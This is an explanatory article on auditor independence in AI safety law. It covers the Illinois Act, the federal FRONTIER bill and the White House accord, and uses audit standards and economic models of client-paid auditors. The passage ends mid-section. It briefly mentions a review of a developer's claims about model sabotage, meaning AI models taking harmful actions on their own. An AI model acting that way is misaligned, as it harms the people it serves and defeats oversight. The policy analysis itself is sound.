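# Auditor independence under AI safety laws: how a paid audit can satisfy the law without giving assurance

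## What an AI safety audit is and why independence matters

In an AI safety audit, an outside party checks an AI developer's safety claims or conduct against stated criteria and signs a conclusion. The practice is modeled on financial auditing, in which accountants examine a company's books to give investors assurance, meaning justified confidence about something they cannot check themselves.

Developers of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, now face a similar demand. Much of the information that bears on safety is confidential, including how a company trained and tested a model and what its staff do with unreleased versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more cannot solve this problem, because some of the details should stay secret and many need an expert to interpret them. An auditor can examine the confidential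 material and report on it. Illinois law requires annual audits from 2028, and six large companies promised the White House in September 2026 to bring in an external auditor or evaluator. However, the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### The three parties

Accountants define an audit partly by who takes part in it. AUASB's *Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2020), the Australian edition of the profession's international framework, names a responsible party (here the AI company), a practitioner (the auditor) and the intended users, who rely on the report. For an AI company, the users include customers, investors, insurers and lawmakers. They also include the public, since the harms can reach people who aren't customers. The company may use the report too, but it cannot be the only user.

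Each party knows something the others do not. The company knows which tests it ran, which incidents it had and what its engineers were worried about. It also knows what else there is to examine. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer usually has several models, including research versions, customer variants and internal tools. An auditor who sees only the flagship product may never learn that a riskier one exists.

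The auditor knows how thoroughly it looked, but readers see only a signed statement. They can't tell whether the auditor asked for a document it never received, or dropped a doubt to meet a deadline.

An audit's readers know which of their decisions depend on it. An insurer pricing a policy can tolerate different errors from a legislator drafting a bill. Auditors call an error "material" when it could reasonably be expected to influence the users' decisions, so to decide which errors are material, an auditor has to judge what those users have at stake.

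The AUASB uses a separate term, "engaging party", for whoever hires the auditor. Under the client-pays model, the audited company is the engaging party because it chooses and pays its auditor, but the definition of an audit doesn't require the two to be the same.

### Criteria, evidence, conclusion

Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the company. They can come from a statute, an industry standard or the company's own rules. AUASB wants criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors would judge the same facts similarly. A vague expectation such as "we take safety seriously" does not qualify, but an auditor can audit a specific statement such as "we test every model for help with biological weapons before release".

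The second kind of statement appears in frontier AI frameworks, the documents developers publish on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Typically, the developer sets capability thresholds, such as a model being able to give real help to someone building a weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent models have crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, triggering stronger protections.

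Someone has to judge when a model has crossed a threshold, which is sometimes hard. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In November 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, concluded from her colleagues' study of Anthropic that the company seemed to have already crossed that threshold. The blogger thezvi quotes her remark in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

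A framework differs from a law in that the company writes it. Brundage and colleagues examined whether the policies of developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta covered four broad kinds of risk. They found that the policies fully covered only information security, and partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence. A framework also differs from a risk report, in which a developer argues that particular models are safe enough.

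Evidence is whatever information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion. AUASB judges it by both quantity and quality, and warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For the promise about biological weapons, its rules of thumb would make a manager's assurance that the tests took place weak evidence. Logs written at the time would be better, and evidence the auditor obtains directly, for instance by rerunning some of the tests, would be better still.

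The auditor gives a written conclusion. It is "clean", which accountants call unmodified, if the auditor found no material problem. It is qualified if it is clean except for some stated matter, and adverse if the auditor found that the company's statement is wrong or that it failed the criteria in a way that is both serious and widespread. An auditor who could not get enough evidence to judge can issue a disclaimer, which declines to give a conclusion.

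### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two audits can both reach a clean conclusion after very different amounts of work. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance by "engagement risk". This is the risk that the auditor signs an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong.

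The AUASB breaks engagement risk into parts. Inherent risk is the chance that the company's claim is wrong to begin with. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. The first two depend on the company, and the auditor has no direct influence over them, but it can lower detection risk by doing more or better work.

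For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces engagement risk to an acceptably low level. The risk is never zero, because auditors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, which in some engagements consists mainly of questioning staff and checking whether the figures are consistent.

With reasonable assurance, the auditor writes that, in its opinion, the company has complied with the law in all material respects. With limited assurance, it writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the company has not complied. An auditor who looked at rather little can truthfully sign the second statement, though a reader outside the profession could easily take it to mean the same as the first. IAASB requires limited assurance to raise users' confidence by an amount that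 is "clearly more than inconsequential". That leaves a wide range, from just above this minimum to just below reasonable assurance, and the auditor judges where in that range an engagement falls. AUASB prohibits an auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance from switching to limited assurance because it could not find the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". They call the lowest "limited assurance", a term accountants also use, but on a different scale. At that level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, sees some non-public information, and relies a good deal on what the company says. At the top level, an auditor could rule out deliberate deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the two lower levels to catch honest errors more readily than fraud, and they judge the two upper levels not yet feasible.

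### What an audit is not

People often use "audit" for three other kinds of check, each of them useful.

A model evaluation measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes one by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology. SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for SecureBio to examine the Astra model before its release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. Such a test can show how a model responds to questions about pathogens, but not whether the company followed its own rules on what to do about the answers. An auditor might use the results as one piece of evidence among many.

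In a certification, a recognised body confirms that an organisation meets a fixed standard, and the organisation can show the certificate to customers. Gomez and colleagues note that AI developers advertise security credentials of this kind, such as ISO and SOC 2, on their websites. The certificate often follows a real audit, but the standard covers general information security, so a developer could meet it in full and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

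Internal audit is a company's own function for checking its controls, and it reports to the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers in the White House accord: safety controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The internal team is in effect an internal audit function. Insiders have an advantage because in principle they can see everything, year-round, while outsiders may never get the critical data. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this drawback in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, but they still prefer third parties because people who work for the company have a conflict of interest when they judge it.

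### Independence and competence

An outsider can have conflicts of interest too, so the accounting profession requires auditors to be independent. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) defines independence in two senses. Independence of mind means that the auditor reaches its conclusion without being swayed by influences that compromise its judgement. Independence in appearance means that the auditor avoids any circumstance so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

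The second sense is included because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, sometimes not even the auditor. IESBA warns that bias can be unconscious. A reader can, however, find out whether the auditor owns shares in the company or sells it other services. An auditor with such ties may still judge fairly, but the reader cannot know that, and an audit that readers have no grounds to trust gives them no assurance, however good the work was.

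A useful audit requires an auditor who is competent as well as independent, and IESBA lists competence as a separate principle. A retired judge with no connection to any AI company would be independent but probably could not make sense of a training log. An engineer who recently left the audited company could read the log easily but might still hold its stock.

The public needs the truth about the company's safety practices, including the unwelcome parts, while the company, which pays for the audit, wants a clean report. The company also has some reason to want the truth. Brundage and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit can find problems before they turn into expensive incidents, and can win over hesitant customers. But the company gets much of the commercial benefit as soon as readers believe the report, whether or not the auditor's work justifies that belief. Because a careful auditor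 and a lax one can sign the same statement, readers cannot easily tell which one the company hired, and they may trust a lax audit even if no one has acted in bad faith.

### How much auditing there is today

Very little third-party work on AI developers fits the definition of an audit. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, wrote that frontier AI auditing, which in their sense requires deep access to non-public information, "does not yet exist". Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They worked under confidential, one-off contracts, looked at models rather than the organisations behind them, and relied on the companies' goodwill for access. Gomez and colleagues, writing at about the same time, saw little evidence that outside assurance covered developers' governance or their compliance with their own frameworks.

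The term "AI audit" has spread faster than the practice of auditing AI. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, started from 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how the parts of AI systems work together. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or conceptualised an audit method instead of applying an existing one. They add that work called AI auditing often lacks independent oversight.

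METR has come closest. METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts along with other materials. Brundage and colleagues count the result among the first audits at their lowest level. It has the main ingredients of an audit, which are a company's claim, an outside reviewer, non-public evidence and a published conclusion. Outside reviewers can also find a company's case inadequate. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was very low. METR does not accept payment for its work, so this review does not show what a paid auditor would have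 written.

METR's deepest investigation of a developer so far lasted about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and gave it access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The main finding, published on November 5, was that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. An accountant would hesitate to call this an audit, because METR was answering a factual question rather than checking the company against a standard. METR came closer to an audit when it compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's account of its findings. It removed most of the evidence that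 METR considered most useful, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) observes that the public must therefore trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

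## What AI safety laws and commitments require of the auditor

METR's investigators had access to Anthropic because the company agreed to it. From 2028, section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor. The state Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

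### Who needs an audit, and of what

The duty applies to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

Each year the developer must retain a third party to audit its compliance with section 10, which contains most of the Act's rules on safety documents. Under that section, the developer must:

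- publish a frontier AI framework and follow it
- explain any material change to the framework within 30 days
- publish a report with each new model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

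The rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor has no general duty to check them.

The developer's duty to have a framework and follow it also starts on January 1, 2028, so an auditor hired that day would have no past compliance to examine. The Act does not set the period an audit must cover or a deadline for finishing it, so the first reports could appear well after the start date.

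### Competence, financial ties and pay

The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial statements, which weren't written for AI safety. An auditor could use the international standard ISAE 3000, but the Act doesn't name it or any other standard.

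The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with no AI specialists on its staff could therefore qualify if it had contracted outside ones. The developer judges whether a firm qualifies when it picks one, because no state body approves auditors in advance.

Under the Illinois Act, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. The Act does not define the term, but accountants normally use it for shares, bonds, loans and similar holdings. On that reading, a developer may not hire an auditor that owns its stock or one in which it has invested. This reading fits the text better than a broader one that covers any stake in the other party's fortunes, because an auditor that hopes for next year's fee has such a stake, and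 the next sentence of the Act allows the developer to pay its auditor.

The narrow ban applies to the developer and the third party but doesn't mention affiliates, so it is unclear whether a developer's parent company could own part of the auditor. It also doesn't mention the individuals who carry out the audit. If a lead auditor held shares in the developer, the report would have to disclose the conflict of interest, but the Act does not clearly forbid that person from signing it.

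The developer may not make any payment, or its size, depend on the audit's results, so it cannot offer a bonus for a clean report. It may lawfully pay a generous flat fee, and the text does not prohibit it from hiring a different auditor the next year after an unwelcome report.

### Access, the report and penalties

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as limits on note-taking and copying, or a requirement to read documents on its premises. The access clause mentions materials but not staff or computer systems, and the Act has no procedure for settling disputes over what is necessary.

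The auditor's report must contain seven items:

- (A) whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10
- (B) any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for doing better
- (C) a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible
- (D) a list of the people who worked on the audit
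- (E) the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- (F) the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed
- (G) the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Item (C) is a strength, because a developer with weak controls can still get through one year without breaking its rules. Item (F) should help an informed reader judge how much work the auditor did before signing. But the Act doesn't specify reasonable or limited assurance. Item (A) requires a description of whether the developer complied. That sounds closer to the positive opinion of a reasonable-assurance report than to the "nothing has come to our attention" of a limited-assurance report, though the text is not conclusive.

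Item (E) requires the audit firm to describe its procedures and disclose the conflicts of interest of the people working on the audit, but it does not expressly require the firm to list its own other dealings with the developer.

The developer receives the report first and must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website within 30 days. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Those officials may request access to the report, but the same clause lets the developer redact what they see. The developer may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify what it removes. It must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. Legislators evidently thought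 the state might sometimes obtain more than the redacted copy, since they exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests.

Only the developer faces penalties under the Act, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer can incur a penalty for failing to have the audit, failing to publish the required documents, making misleading statements about its compliance, or breaking its own framework. An auditor that describes a material deviation from that framework under item (B) may therefore give the Attorney General grounds for a penalty against the company that pays its fee.

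### What the Illinois text leaves out

Section 10(d) lacks much of what an accountant would expect in an independence rule. It does not mention consulting, so a firm could design a developer's safety controls and assess them under item (C) a few months later. It also does not limit fee dependence, the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client, so a small firm could earn nearly all its income from the developer it audits.

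The Act has no rotation rule requiring a developer to change its audit firm or lead auditor after some years, and no cooling-off period before people who move between the developer and the auditor may work on the audit. An engineer could leave a developer's safety team on Friday and join its auditors on Monday. The report would have to mention this only if it counted as a conflict of interest, and the Act does not define that term either.

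No public body licenses auditors or inspects their work. A developer that dismisses its auditor partway through an audit doesn't have to announce it, because the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives a report. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false or careless conclusion, although other laws, such as those against fraud, remain in force.

Some of these gaps may be narrower in practice. The Act calls for an "independent" audit under generally accepted standards, and the accounting profession's standards come with their own independence rules. A court could decide that an audit was not independent if the auditor was also the developer's consultant. A licensed accounting firm must in any case follow its profession's ethics code. But the Act does not require the auditor to be an accountant. A cybersecurity consultancy or a research nonprofit could do the audit,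 and it is unclear which professional rules, if any, would bind it.

The legislature gave no agency express power to write rules on auditors' independence, so the first test of what the Act requires may be a lawsuit by the Attorney General. The legislature could also add the missing rules itself. The emergency management agency must report to it every year, starting by January 1, 2029, and may recommend changes to the Act.

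### The federal bill

Section 4(c) of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a national audit on the same pattern. The bill, H.R. 9925, is dated July 23, 2026, and its lead sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill is not law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

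The bill's clauses on competence, financial interest and pay tied to results closely follow the Illinois wording and leave much the same gaps, though there are several differences.

The federal auditor would check compliance with the developer's own framework, while the Illinois auditor checks compliance with everything in section 10. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which no Illinois agency has express power to do.

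The bill would also cover different companies. It would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded company with little revenue could therefore need an audit under the bill but not in Illinois.

The federal auditor would have a right to "timely" access to records, personnel and systems as well as materials. The developer would send officials a redacted copy of the audit report. Another clause would require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which seems to include the audit report.

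Penalties could be far higher. The limit is $1 million per violation, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so an audit 100 days late could in theory lead to $100 million in penalties. Like the Illinois law, section 4 penalises only the developer.

For the very largest developers, the bill adds a separate assessment by government-licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs would face federal conflict-of-interest rules that would not apply to the compliance auditor.

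The bill's effect on the Illinois audit is uncertain. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in third-party audits, among other areas. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had still not appeared. Illinois's emergency management agency can also designate a federal regime that developers may follow instead of the state Act, provided that regime requires audits substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's.

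### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish frontier AI frameworks, but neither requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds "no analog" to the Illinois audit duty in either law. But Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York requires a single independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. Latham & Watkins is probably right, since DLA Piper also treats Illinois as the first state with an audit requirement.

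The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip this if a model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. This is a model evaluation rather than an audit, but here too the developer chooses the evaluator.

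### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses. Each company promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

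The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so it largely sets its own criteria. The words "or evaluator" also widen its choice, because a group that only tests models might qualify. An independent committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports, and none of the accord's four layers of controls and audits provides for publishing them.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable, and that the leaders of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the White House meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Instead, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

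The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced several after meeting with the six companies, in a statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

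A company must hire its auditor by December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that nothing fixes when the auditor must finish. The company must also hire the auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards for the auditor to check, so an auditor who starts in December may find the company still writing them. The company may well ask the auditor for advice, and an auditor who helps to write the standards will later judge controls it helped to shape.

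The auditor's job has become less clear. In the accord, the auditor checks whether the company's controls work, but in the December statement, the internal team and the auditor are there "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Independence rule | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, section 10(d) | Law; audits from January 2028 | Annual audit of compliance with section 10, including the developer's own framework | No financial interest; no pay tied to results | State officials and the public, with redactions |
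| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | House bill, not passed | Annual audit of compliance with the developer's own framework | Same as Illinois | Officials and the public, with redactions; apparently a full copy for the Under Secretary |
| California SB 53 | Law | None required | None | No audit report |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | None required | None | No audit report |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code | Model tests by external evaluators, with exemptions | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | EU AI Office |
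| White House accord | Voluntary; auditor hired by December 31, 2026; minimum standards for controls by January 31, 2027 | Assessment of whether controls work as intended | "Independent", without a definition | Committee of the company's board |

### The argument over undefined terms

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with checks of very different rigour. Desai imagines a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on a developer's safety controls. The firm's objectivity would be in doubt if it had helped to design those controls, and customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if major risks fell outside the scope.

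Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. She recommends minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. An established firm could meet these conditions more easily than a new competitor, so her financial interest is a reason to examine her recommendations closely. It matters much less for her criticism, which anyone can check against a one-page document.

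Other critics think better definitions would not be enough, because the companies can still withdraw. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits to be mandatory for all frontier developers. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, argues that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

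There is a reasonable case for leaving standards open at first, because AI changes faster than legislators can amend a statute, and a testing method written into law could soon be out of date. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, made this argument when praising the FRONTIER Act, under which competing verifiers would develop their own methods and the government could revoke their licences for poor work. Little of this auditing has been done yet, so a strict definition could also have left the six companies with nobody to hire, or with firms that meet every formal test but lack the technical expertise. It might have excluded a research nonprofit such as METR. A short, loose text may also have been easier for six competitors to sign. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, and the text allows that lawmakers might later codify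 its steps.

This case is much stronger for audit methods than for independence. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer, so auditors will have to experiment. But it takes no new science to decide whether an auditor may also consult for the company, or whether readers should know about the other contracts between them. In the rules for IVOs, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors left methods open but directed the Commerce Department to regulate conflicts of interest. Under the accord, the audited companies will develop the standards themselves. Any of them could answer much of Desai's criticism by publishing its auditor's name, the scope of the work and the other business the two do together, but the accord does not require this.

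## Why an auditor paid by the client leans towards the client

The Illinois Act bars a developer from tying its auditor's pay to the results, but the developer can still replace the auditor the next year. Even an auditor on a flat fee therefore has a reason to keep its client happy. Economists have studied this incentive since the early 1980s, mainly in accounting and credit rating. Psychologists have also found that people who work for a client tend to see things the client's way even when they are trying to be fair.

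### Why a returning client is valuable

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained why an auditor has more to gain from keeping a client than from finding a new one. In the first year, an auditor has to learn how the company works. At an AI developer, that would mean finding out which models exist, where the test logs are and who approves a release. In later years the auditor's costs fall because it already knows these things, while a rival would still have to pay to learn them. The existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its costs without losing the client to a cheaper bid. Economists call this extra profit a quasi-rent.

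Because the later years are profitable, auditors compete hard for the first contract and sometimes bid below cost, a practice called low-balling. DeAngelo argued that the danger to independence comes from the future profits the auditor would lose if the client left, not from a need to win back the first-year loss. That loss is gone whatever the auditor reports, so it should not affect the report.

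Changing auditors is expensive for the client too, because it has to explain its systems again, so it may threaten to leave without meaning it. But the auditor can't be sure the client is bluffing, and an unwelcome report makes the client more likely to leave.

### When softening a finding pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer released a model before finishing a safety test that its own framework requires. The auditor could report a material deviation, or it could soften the finding into a minor "opportunity for improvement". If the auditor cared only about money, it would soften the finding when

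**q × V > p × D**

where:

- q is how much reporting the finding adds to the chance of losing the client
- V is the present value of the future profit from that client
- p is the chance that someone later exposes the softened finding
- D is what the auditor would then lose, including other clients and legal costs.

In an example with invented figures, an auditor expects a profit of $0.9 million a year from a developer for eight years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this profit is worth about $4.8 million today (V). If reporting the finding adds 40 percentage points to the chance of losing the client (q = 0.4), softening it protects $1.9 million on average. The auditor puts the chance of exposure at 5% (p = 0.05) and the damage at $20 million (D), an expected loss of $1.0 million. Softening the finding therefore leaves the auditor about $0.9 million better off on average. Reporting it would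 pay better only if the chance of exposure were above roughly 10%.

Suppose the same auditor also earns $2 million a year in profit from consulting for the developer, and would lose that work along with the audit. V rises to about $15.5 million, so softening the finding protects $6.2 million. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 31% before reporting paid better. The finding and the audit fee are unchanged, but the auditor has much more to lose by reporting it. This is one reason accountants worry about non-audit services, which are consulting or other work that an audit firm sells to a company it audits.

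The condition describes a financial pressure and does not predict what any particular auditor will do. Many auditors would report the finding anyway, out of conscience or professional pride. The condition also treats the choice as a single event. An auditor that calls a problem minor this year will find it awkward to call the same problem serious next year, so one softened finding can lead to others.

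The pressure can also differ within a firm. A partner whose career depends on one large client would suffer badly if that client left, while the whole firm would share the damage from a scandal. METR takes no payment for its reviews, so its V in fees is zero, but it does depend on developers for access.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, derived a similar condition for credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that an investment will default. The company that issues the investment pays the agency for the rating. In their model, an agency that privately learns an investment is bad gives it a good rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected cost to the agency's reputation. That cost is the chance that the investment fails and exposes the agency, multiplied by the future profits the agency would lose.

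The model also implies that agencies inflate ratings more readily for large issuers and repeat issuers. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by He, Qian and Strahan that found more favourable ratings for large issuers of structured products (investments assembled from many loans). There were few such clients. In a sample of deals built on subprime mortgages, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Auditors of frontier AI may have even fewer potential clients, since only six companies signed the White House accord. A specialist firm that lost one of them could lose a large part of its market.

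### Shopping for a favourable opinion

A developer can approach several auditors and hire the one most likely to give a favourable conclusion, a practice called opinion shopping. If it finds a lenient auditor this way, it does not need to pressure that auditor later.

Letting clients choose their auditors can mislead readers even if every auditor is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp showed this in a 2009 model of credit ratings, in which every agency truthfully reports what it finds. The agencies' findings differ because their information is imperfect, and the issuer buys the most flattering rating. Investors who don't allow for this selection are too optimistic. Less precise information makes the findings differ more, so the issuer gains more by shopping around.

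Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has seriously breached its framework and any honest auditor has a 20% chance of missing the breach. If the developer hires the first auditor it meets, it has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it first gets preliminary views from three auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and hires one that sees no problem, its chance rises to 49%. If better methods cut each auditor's chance of missing the breach to 5%, shopping among three would raise the developer's chance from 5% to 14%. AI safety auditors have few settled methods, so the first case may be closer to their situation.

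In the model by Bolton and colleagues, agencies may also lie. An agency sets its fee, examines the investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand these incentives and discount a good rating, but others take it at face value. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating. For a broad range of assumptions, the market is less efficient with two agencies than with one. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail.

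Shopping happened in practice too. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledged that there was a lot of it.

In Illinois, the duty to publish would stop a developer from ordering three finished reports and releasing only the most favorable one. But the developer could still sound out several firms before hiring one, or dismiss an auditor partway through the audit. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping around.

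The ban on pay tied to results would not stop clients from shopping for a favourable auditor. Bolton and colleagues examined a similar reform, in which issuers pay the credit rating agency before it proposes a rating. In their model, paying in advance removes the agency's incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers keep shopping for better ones unless they must disclose every rating they requested.

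These results bear on the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations, whose supporters expect competition to improve assessment methods. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Verifiers would then compete for the approval of the companies they judge, and some might do so by being easy to satisfy. A licence that the government can revoke would limit this if the government can tell when a verifier has been too lenient.

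### How little a certifier needs to reveal

A certifier with no competitors may also have reason to tell buyers little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier that learns how good each seller's product is and chooses how much to tell buyers. In a class of cases, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether the product meets a minimal standard. It can still keep a large share of what sellers and buyers gain from trading.

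Suppose that customers who knew how safe each AI developer's product was would pay nothing for the least safe and $100 million for the safest, with the rest spread evenly between. Customers assume that a developer without a certificate is the least safe. The only certifier sells the same certificate to any developer for slightly less than $50 million. Customers know that certified developers are average as a group, so they pay each of them $50 million. A developer that refuses the certificate gets nothing, so even the safest one buys it. The certifier collects almost all the money, and customers learn practically nothing about how safe any particular developer is.

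Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, start from a version of this case but change one assumption, so that sellers know only part of the truth about their own products. This fits frontier AI better, because developers are unsure what their own models can do. A certifier can then provide information both by getting sellers to reveal what they already know and by running tests that produce new evidence.

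Celik and Strausz find that a monopoly certifier would fully reveal what sellers already know but would hold back on testing to gather new evidence, even if testing cost it nothing. It reveals what sellers know by offering certificates at different prices, since each seller's choice shows buyers how confident that seller is. Testing is less profitable because confident sellers, who are more likely to pass, value an informative test more than doubtful sellers do. If the certifier offers doubtful sellers a good test at a price they will accept, confident sellers will want the same deal, and the certifier has to leave them more of the profit. It can avoid this by giving doubtful sellers a weaker test, or in some cases no test. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should concentrate on getting certifiers to gather new evidence.

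These results are about a monopoly, and Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. He assumes that certifiers commit in advance to a rule on what they will disclose. Bolton and colleagues reach nearly the opposite view of competition because they assume that rating agencies make no such commitment, that issuers can suppress ratings they dislike, and that some investors believe whatever they read. Whether more competition would make AI audits more informative therefore depends on whether readers can see which auditors a developer approached and whether they know enough to discount a weak report. Neither condition seems likely to hold for most of the public at present.

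### Bias without dishonesty

An auditor may also favour the client without deliberately hiding the truth. Many findings are open to interpretation, and the auditor may sincerely adopt the reading that suits the client.

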